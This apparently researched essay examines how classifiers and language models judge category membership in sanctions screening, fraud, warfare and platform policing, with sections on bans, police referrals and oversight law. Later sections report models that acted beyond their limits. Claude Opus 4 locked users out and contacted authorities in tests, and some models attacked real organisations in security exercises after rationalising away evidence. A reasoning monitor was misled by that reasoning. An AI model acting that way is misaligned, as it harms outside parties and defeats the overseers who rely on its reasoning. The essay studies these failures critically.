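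Random re-checks measure how many entries have gone wrong. If an agency checks 300 randomly chosen entries against an independent source and finds no errors, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the list is wrong. Such a sample would probably miss one school wrongly listed among 1,000 military targets, so an army needs to re-check every site before attacking it. Agencies should also investigate some people the classifier did not flag. This shows what they are missing and provides training data that do not depend on where they looked before.

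An agency can check whether reviewers' standards have shifted by putting the same ambiguous cases into their queue every few months, with the names changed. If reviewers confirm 30 percent of them as fraud in January and 45 percent in June, their idea of fraud has probably widened. The same test works on a language model and is especially useful after an update or late in a long session.

A change log should record every new definition, threshold and data source, who approved it and why. HMRC would have seen in such a log that the Home Office had begun to search five years of travel data instead of one. The log should also list who uses the category and for what. The Dutch tax authority did not record who viewed, changed or exported FSV's entries, and staff had copied some into spreadsheets that colleagues without access to the database could read.

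## Tests of language models on judgments of membership

A language model can read a whole case file, including notes that older software ignores, and give reasons for its verdict. It could reduce wrongful harm in two ways, by separating members of a category from non-members more accurately and by reporting its confidence accurately. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on sanctions lists and simulated wars, but none of the tests below used benefit claims.

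### Comparing the names of organisations

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve study, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested models from four families. The larger ones were Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variant with the same meaning and a lookalike with a different meaning. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." The models and several fuzzy-matching methods rated each of the 2,756 pairs, half of which were true matches, from 0 to 100.

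On average, across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in 0.007 seconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that accepts exact matches and fuzzy scores above 98, rejects scores below 45 and sends only the rest to a language model. The cascade cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy, but they had chosen the two limits using results from the same study.

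Together, the two improvements multiply the likelihood ratio by about 14 (1.11 divided by 0.08). Suppose a bank screens 10 million parties, 100 of whom are on a sanctions list, and its old software flags 80 percent of the listed parties and 0.8 percent of the others. The software's likelihood ratio is then 100.

| | Old software | With the study's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Listed parties flagged | 80 | 89 |
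| Other parties flagged | 80,000 | 6,400 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The bank would raise 73,600 fewer false alerts, which would greatly benefit its customers and staff. But nearly 99 in every 100 remaining alerts would be false, so the bank could not fairly refuse anyone because of an alert alone.

Even this calculation may be too optimistic. The names and addresses came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, and none of the names belonged to a person. GPT-4o wrote the close variants, which Allen and Hatfield then reviewed. They counted "Haven Banking Co." and "Havin Bank Limited" as different, but one could be a misspelling of the other, and the names alone aren't enough to tell. Comparing names also can't distinguish two people who share one, which was Sergio Ramirez's problem. If many of a bank's false alerts involve people who share a name, a better name matcher will remove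 far fewer than 92 percent of the bank's false alerts.

### Clearing alerts about people

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records about people, companies, ships and other subjects, labelled using analysts' decisions about which records matched. One pair concerns two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. OpenSanctions' rule-based software gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although the men's records list different fathers and national identity numbers.

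The error rates below follow from the study's published results.

| | True matches found | Non-matches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 99% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 3% |

The non-matches were hard to distinguish from matches because an earlier search had discarded records with nothing in common. About 99 percent of the matches GPT-4o reported were correct, but 77 percent of all the pairs were true matches. If only one pair in 1,000 were a true match, about 2.5 percent of the reported matches would be correct at the same error rates.

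The prompt told the models to treat two records as the same entity unless they found a contradiction, and not to count missing information as a difference. This rule makes sense for a company merging duplicate records. A bank that used it to judge customers would presume that they were on the list, and a customer whose file lacked a date of birth might have nothing to disprove it.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested the opposite presumption, allowing models to clear a customer only on clear evidence, such as an incompatible date of birth or a different name. Small discrepancies, such as spelling variants or a swapped day and month, did not count. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 artificial customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers,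 reviewed the alerts. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared customers only when the dates of birth conflicted.

| | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers sent for further review, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The models cleared more innocent customers than the date rule did because they could compare names. Some customers shared a date of birth with a listed person but had a similar but different surname, and the date rule could not clear any of them. Gemma sent on 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered an alert. If one alert in 1,000 concerned a listed person, about 19 percent of the customers Gemma sent on would be listed, compared with 0.6 percent of those the rule sent on. This is the strongest evidence here that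 a more capable reviewer can protect innocent people, although real customers may be harder to tell apart than the artificial ones in the test.

The models, however, missed more listed people than the rule did. Before the experiment, Huyut had set a limit on how many more a model could miss, and at first all three models met it. Huyut then found that a programming error had given 21 of the listed customers dates of birth that conflicted with the list. The rule had correctly cleared them, but the analysis had counted each as a miss. The table leaves out those 21 customers. Without them, the rule missed nobody and no model met the limit.

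Each model failed differently. DeepSeek usually mistook a small date discrepancy for a conflict, and Gemma often treated a reordered or mistyped name as a different one. In 17 of Qwen's 24 misses, the model assessed the name and date correctly but cleared the customer anyway. A supervisor who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary code could catch this error by checking whether the decision follows from the stated reasons. Huyut also suggests using a rule to compare the dates and a model to compare only the names, but did not test this.

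The initial fuzzy search missed many more listed people before any model reviewed their names. It found only 69 percent of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings. A better reviewer would not catch the people missed at this stage, because it receives only the alerts that the search raises.

### Base rates and the cost of mistakes

A 2024 study found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, according to *CogBias* (2026). Newer models do much better when the problem states the necessary numbers. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues gave models a set of past cases and asked how likely a certain outcome was in a new one. They separately asked the models to choose an action under nine trade-offs between the two kinds of mistake. Since the researchers knew the correct probability, they could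 tell a wrong estimate from a bad decision.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on the simplest problems when they could reason before answering. With five features per case, Gemini and Claude made errors, mainly in the probabilities. Some of these errors may have come from reasonable readings of the data, because the problems did not say how the features combined, and the errors shrank when the researchers scored the answers under another assumption.

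With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made errors even on the simplest problems, in which Sun and colleagues told it the probability. It chose the action implied by that probability only 87 to 90 percent of the time. An agency can avoid this error by asking the model for a probability and using ordinary code to apply the cost formula, but the code will not correct a bad estimate.

Real case files seldom state the base rate, so a model must rely on whatever estimate it formed in training. *MoBayes* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, working alone, was much worse at diagnosing rare diseases than common ones. A system that combined the smaller GPT-5.4-nano with a separate program for calculating probabilities did almost equally well on both. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's weakness to medical texts, which mention common diseases more often. With benefit fraud, a model might instead overestimate how common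 fraud is, because news stories describe frauds and rarely describe honest claims, but that is a guess. An agency can reduce the risk by measuring its own base rate and giving it to the model.

The order of the questions can also change a model's answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were told that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. They then estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. Claude answered 100 percent in all 210 sessions in which it first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. When that question came last, its typical answer was 95 percent, which would fall short of a 97 percent standard of proof.

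Both models also criticised a hypothetical person for reasoning from base rates, as the models themselves had done. If an agency uses a model to check an investigator's reasoning, the model might therefore apply a different standard from the one it uses when it judges a case itself.

### Scores that make thresholds hard to set

An agency that plans a harsher penalty should require a higher probability of guilt, which means raising the threshold. Language models' scores can make this difficult. *ConformalGuard* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave only 11 and 10 distinct scores, respectively, when screening emails for phishing. In the Federal Reserve study, most scores were close to 0 or 100, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 made little difference. Allen and Hatfield regard this as an advantage, because a bank could choose a high threshold without missing many more matches.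 But a stricter threshold would also remove few of the remaining false alerts.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money. Its designers wanted to block less than 1 percent of honest sessions, but so many honest sessions shared the highest risk score that any threshold strict enough to guarantee this would have let every session through, including the fraudulent ones. They accepted a looser threshold, and in three runs the system blocked 0.9, 1.9 and 1.5 percent of honest sessions.

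Small tests can miss differences of this size. In the same benchmark, one check raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate samples, which is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 3.8 percent. If 1 percent of cases were fraudulent, about four out of five flags from a check with that rate would be wrong, even if it caught every fraud.

### Telling civilians from combatants

In a simulation described in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models that could interpret images defended an area against hostile drones. Birds also approached, as did civilian drones that looked much like the hostile ones. Over 240 games, the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more. If birds had been the only harmless objects, the false positive rate would have been almost zero. Any published rate therefore depends on how closely the innocent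 cases in the test resemble those the classifier should flag.

Wording, like appearance, can mislead a model. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked four small open-weight models (Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B) to sort reports from Nigeria and Cameroon into types of event, such as battles and violence against civilians. Adding phrases that made an actor seem less legitimate changed up to 34 percent of the classifications in Nigeria and 67 percent in Cameroon. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on 81,104 African conflict events almost never changed their answers.

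Muki and Owolabi nevertheless found that the specially trained models labelled events involving state and non-state forces differently. In Nigeria, one model labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians 31 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. That gap alone does not establish bias, because the other groups may really have attacked civilians more often, and the model's error rates for the two groups did not differ detectably. The evidence of bias is stronger for Mistral 7B, which was 22.5 percentage points less likely to identify attacks on civilians in Nigeria when state forces had carried them out than when other groups had.

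Larger models follow the law of war more often than small ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and measured how often their plans respected the relevant legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent, compared with 31 to 39 percent for three small models. The scores for Claude and GPT may be somewhat too high because both models also served on the panel of three that graded the answers, although the panel followed checklists written by military lawyers.

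Earlier models showed less restraint in a different kind of test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Every model chose civilian targets in some runs, and the share of runs ranged from 17 percent for one model to 67 percent for another.

According to Li and colleagues, most violations occurred because a model failed to identify that a constraint applied, not because it identified the constraint and violated it anyway. Better legal reasoning should reduce such failures when the target is described correctly. It would not have protected the Minab school if the model's only input had been the outdated record.

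### Forecasts and accusations

Forecasting contests provide the best evidence that AI systems' probabilities have improved. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Forecasters score well by giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't, so the bots could hardly have caught up while remaining badly overconfident. However, the result applies to the best systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

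A second contest, ForecastBench, had a similar result in July 2026, when its organisers concluded that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But some of its questions come with a market price, which already combines many people's judgments, and a caseworker deciding whether a claimant lied has no such price to copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had convincingly beaten the market price.

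The larger difference is that an accusation may never be checked against the truth, as a forecast is. Metaculus' *FutureEval* scores the models as its questions resolve. If events to which a bot gives a 90 percent chance happen only 70 percent of the time, its developer will find out and can correct it. But if an accused person does not appeal, the agency's records may show a fraud whether or not there was one.

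Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 claimants a 90 percent probability of having committed fraud, but half of them are innocent. If 7 percent of the innocent claimants appeal and win, in line with Michigan's appeal rate, the agency will correct 35 cases and record the other 965 as fraud. The model will seem to have been right 96.5 percent of the time, and its 90 percent estimates will look too low. If developers train its successor on those records, the data will include the other 465 innocent people as examples of fraud.

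## Capable AI systems that act on their own judgments, and the rules on who decides

The companies that run language models also use them to look for dangerous users. OpenAI's automated systems, which include classifiers and reasoning models, scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence and other breaches of its rules. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but someone reported to the police may not learn of the report until an officer arrives.

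OpenAI therefore has one threshold for banning a user and a higher one for referring them to the police. This fits the cost formula, since losing a chatbot account is much less serious than being arrested. The hard part is deciding where to set the higher threshold.

### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an education assistant at a nearby school. Another 27 people were injured. Jung (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean lawyer's column, describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its standard for referring a case to the police. Victims and their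 families, who began suing in April, say OpenAI's safety team had recommended telling the police, but managers decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. Nobody has yet established how specific the conversations were or whether a report would have prevented the killings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The policy described above appeared a few days later and did not mention the shooting, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out. Under that policy, staff can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

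Hindsight makes this case look easier than it was. Judging the threshold requires knowing how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone. The right threshold also depends on what the police do next, and a company that sends reports to police forces around the world doesn't know what that will be. If missing a killer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, the cost formula supports referring anyone with more than a 0.1 percent chance of carrying out an attack. If a referral leads to weeks in jail, and that is 100 times as bad as a visit, the threshold rises to about 9 percent.

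According to Jung, victims may accuse a company of negligence if it stays silent, but the company may break privacy law if it hands over private conversations when nobody is in urgent danger. A company that screens its users may even bear more legal responsibility than one that doesn't.

### Referrals and bans in numbers

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to including the number of referrals or their error rate.

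The total number of referrals is almost no guide to their accuracy. If a chatbot had, hypothetically, 500 million users, 200 referrals would mean that the company had reported at most one innocent user in 2.5 million, whether all 200 people were dangerous or none were.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, police arrested a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because the same sentence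 means different things in a story written with a chatbot and in a request for practical help. The public facts do not show whether the case was a prevented murder or a false positive.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes more about its bans. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2025) and its updates of January and July 2026 give these totals, from which the last two rows are calculated:

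| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, such as use from a country it does not serve, so the table is weak evidence of how well it identifies violent people. The table does show how uncertain the error rate is when few people appeal. In early 2026, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts if the unchallenged bans were wrong as often as the challenged ones, or 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. The true number is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal but many will not bother. One person can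 also hold many accounts, so if spammers caused much of the increase, the number of people banned could be well below the number of accounts.

Some users whose accounts Anthropic flags but doesn't ban may have to prove who they are to appeal. Since July 2026 the company has been able to ask them for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). It says this affects a small subset of users and gives them an alternative to outright suspension. However, innocent users flagged by mistake may still have to hand over biometric data.

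Referrals for child abuse images are far more common than those for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports of such images in the first half of 2026. Many companies find these images by checking whether files match a database of known ones. Deciding whether somebody who writes about a shooting intends to carry it out requires a prediction, which no database can confirm.

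### Two police reports by Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

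Anthropic had good reason to take such a threat seriously. Brinsa notes that, days later, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But the company was both the intended victim and the judge of the evidence. The American Prospect reported that the company declined to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. Without the messages, the police could not assess the threat independently.

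About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the case. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary. If so, the messages may be good evidence of what she was thinking, but not that she meant to frighten anyone. They also don't prove whether she would have carried out the shooting.

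Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for calling the police, but does not argue that it should have kept quiet in either case. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". Such a list could reveal an escalating danger that no single message shows. It could also repeat the failures of the Dutch fraud blacklist unless entries expire and staff remove people they have cleared.

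### Models that reported people themselves

In these cases people decided whether to call the police. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published account of the model's behaviour before release, describes tests in which the model made that decision itself. When researchers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools such as email, and an instruction to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of systems or contacted journalists and the authorities. In one example it emailed US regulators about falsified drug-trial data at an invented company. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, no such case was known outside tests.

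The wrongdoing was real within the tests' fictional scenarios, so reporting it was arguably right. In an ordinary office, the same documents might be a training exercise, a draft novel or a forgery meant to get a colleague into trouble. If a model read the files of 100 million honest users, mistook one in 10,000 for a criminal and reported them on its own, the police would receive 10,000 false accusations. The system card warned that such interventions could misfire when users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

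Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, tells it to treat reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation as essentially ruled out for now. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could in principle be justified for severe misconduct once other options had failed. It gives three reasons against it, and better judgment would remove only the first: Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI.

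### Real companies mistaken for practice targets

Later in 2026, Anthropic's tests produced strong evidence that the models' judgment was not good enough. The company had asked several Claude models to break into fictional targets in cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In four incidents, models attacked real organisations. The category "simulated target" marks what may be attacked, because an attack that is harmless practice on a simulated target is a crime against anyone else.

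Anthropic's first account of the attacks, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security firm's database. When researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to be a sign of real systems. The model was therefore able to recognise such evidence, but during the attack it had clearly done so in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent.

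The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this up to 88 percent of the time just after it had settled on its plan. The rate soon fell to about 15 percent and later almost to zero, then rose to around 30 percent near the end. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent.

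Under the cost formula, attacking when there is a 5 percent chance that the target is real implies that a real attack is at most 19 times as bad as failing an exercise. Few people would accept that ratio. The model could have changed its action, but instead it revised the probability until the action seemed acceptable. An agency that took the probability from a model and applied the threshold in ordinary code would not be protected from this, because the model changed the estimate itself.

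The model's behaviour was partly excusable, because its instructions described everything as simulated and it was reasonable to keep believing that despite some contrary evidence. But stronger evidence did not change its behaviour much either. When the researchers edited the record to make the target look more real, the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent at one key point, but the model took the same harmful steps about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from attacking by that route.

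Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. TransUnion had similarly matched car buyers to terrorists by name. The model attacked the same company in four separate runs. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

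A third model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of the researchers' reruns it kept going.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen did better. A human supervisor who reads a model's explanation instead of the evidence can be misled in the same way as the monitor that missed the case.

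The models never tried to hide what they had done or pursued goals beyond the exercise. Newer models behave better. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so their error rate against real targets could be lower.

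### What the rules require

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because having a person sign off each case may take the decision outside the rule. European regulators have said that this person must have real authority to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a company that supplies flags cannot always shift responsibility to whoever acts on them.

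The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through software design. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems, and that they remain aware of automation bias. The Act classes systems that decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, but it exempts software that detects financial fraud from its credit-scoring category and does not apply to military uses. The Article 14 requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as benefits and policing, until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

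The US military's Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Most weapons that select and attack targets on their own need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber operations or software like Maven that recommends targets to a person. Because it is an internal policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

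The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international law instead. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the rest, such as where and for how long they may operate. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty that most countries want.

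In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, were in dispute over who decides how the military may use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued an ultimatum demanding access for "all lawful purposes", according to The Nerd Stash, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. In June SC Media was still reporting disagreements between the company and the Trump administration over access to its tools.

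Both sides had a serious argument. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, and a supplier that can switch off a weapon has power over national defence that nobody voted for. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer what a product cannot do safely. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, and accepted that such weapons might one day be needed. That position does not settle what should happen when the models improve.

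### Whether a better classifier should decide

The case for delegating the decision to software is that people also make fatal mistakes. Suppose officers wrongly hit 50 civilian sites in every 1,000 strikes and software would hit 20. Requiring a human decision would then mean losing 30 more sites and everyone in them, to uphold a principle that the victims might not share.

An army has a third option, which is to let the software choose targets and give a person the power to cancel strikes. Without that option, the argument for removing the person would be very strong. But a reviewer who can only cancel strikes cannot directly add a wrongful one, however careless. If this reviewer caught half of the software's mistakes, the number of wrongful strikes would fall from 20 to 10. The argument for removing the person must therefore rest on the harm from delay and from wrongly cancelled strikes,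 which may leave an enemy free to kill others. That harm can be decisive against an incoming missile, where there are only seconds to respond. It is much smaller for a building that has been on a list for ten years, and close to zero for a benefit payment.

A reviewer may still do harm indirectly if everyone else checks less carefully because they expect a person to look later. Human error also does not show that the error occurs in the final decision. At Minab, people had failed to correct a record, and a machine that used the same record would have relied on the same error.

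One objection to letting software make these decisions is that people must be able to contest them. This is a good reason to require notice, an explanation and a delay before the harm, but a weaker reason to require that a human make the initial decision. Software could warn a claimant, stop the payment a month later and leave any appeal to a person. Rahinah Ibrahim, by contrast, faced human officials throughout and could not find out why they had listed her. An appeal cannot help people killed in an air strike, so in war the safeguards have to come before the strike.

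A second reply is that if an agency replaces 1,000 caseworkers with copies of one model, a claimant whom one copy misjudges may get the same answer from every other copy. A second copy is also a weak check on the first if it makes the same mistakes. But copies don't always agree, and in the Mythos 5 tests, fresh copies recognised evidence that the original had explained away. A copy that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning is therefore a better reviewer than one that has, although separate copies can still make the same mistake, as the four Opus 4.7 runs show.

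Human institutions make correlated errors too. Robodebt applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and its staff had used the same rule by hand. With a model, a developer can at least reproduce an error and correct it everywhere at once. The objection is therefore strongest against using one model for both the decision and the appeal, and it does not rule out using a model for one of them.

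The third reply is that somebody must be responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. But a government can make an official answerable for choosing the system, its threshold and its tests, just as it can make a company liable for a dangerous product. Requiring a human signature can make matters worse, because an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target takes the blame for a decision that the people who designed the process largely made.

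Holding people responsible for a decision also depends on records. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are asking for OpenAI's internal documents because they cannot otherwise establish who decided against calling the police. Jung recommends that companies set their criteria in advance and keep an unalterable record of the grounds for each decision and who approved it.
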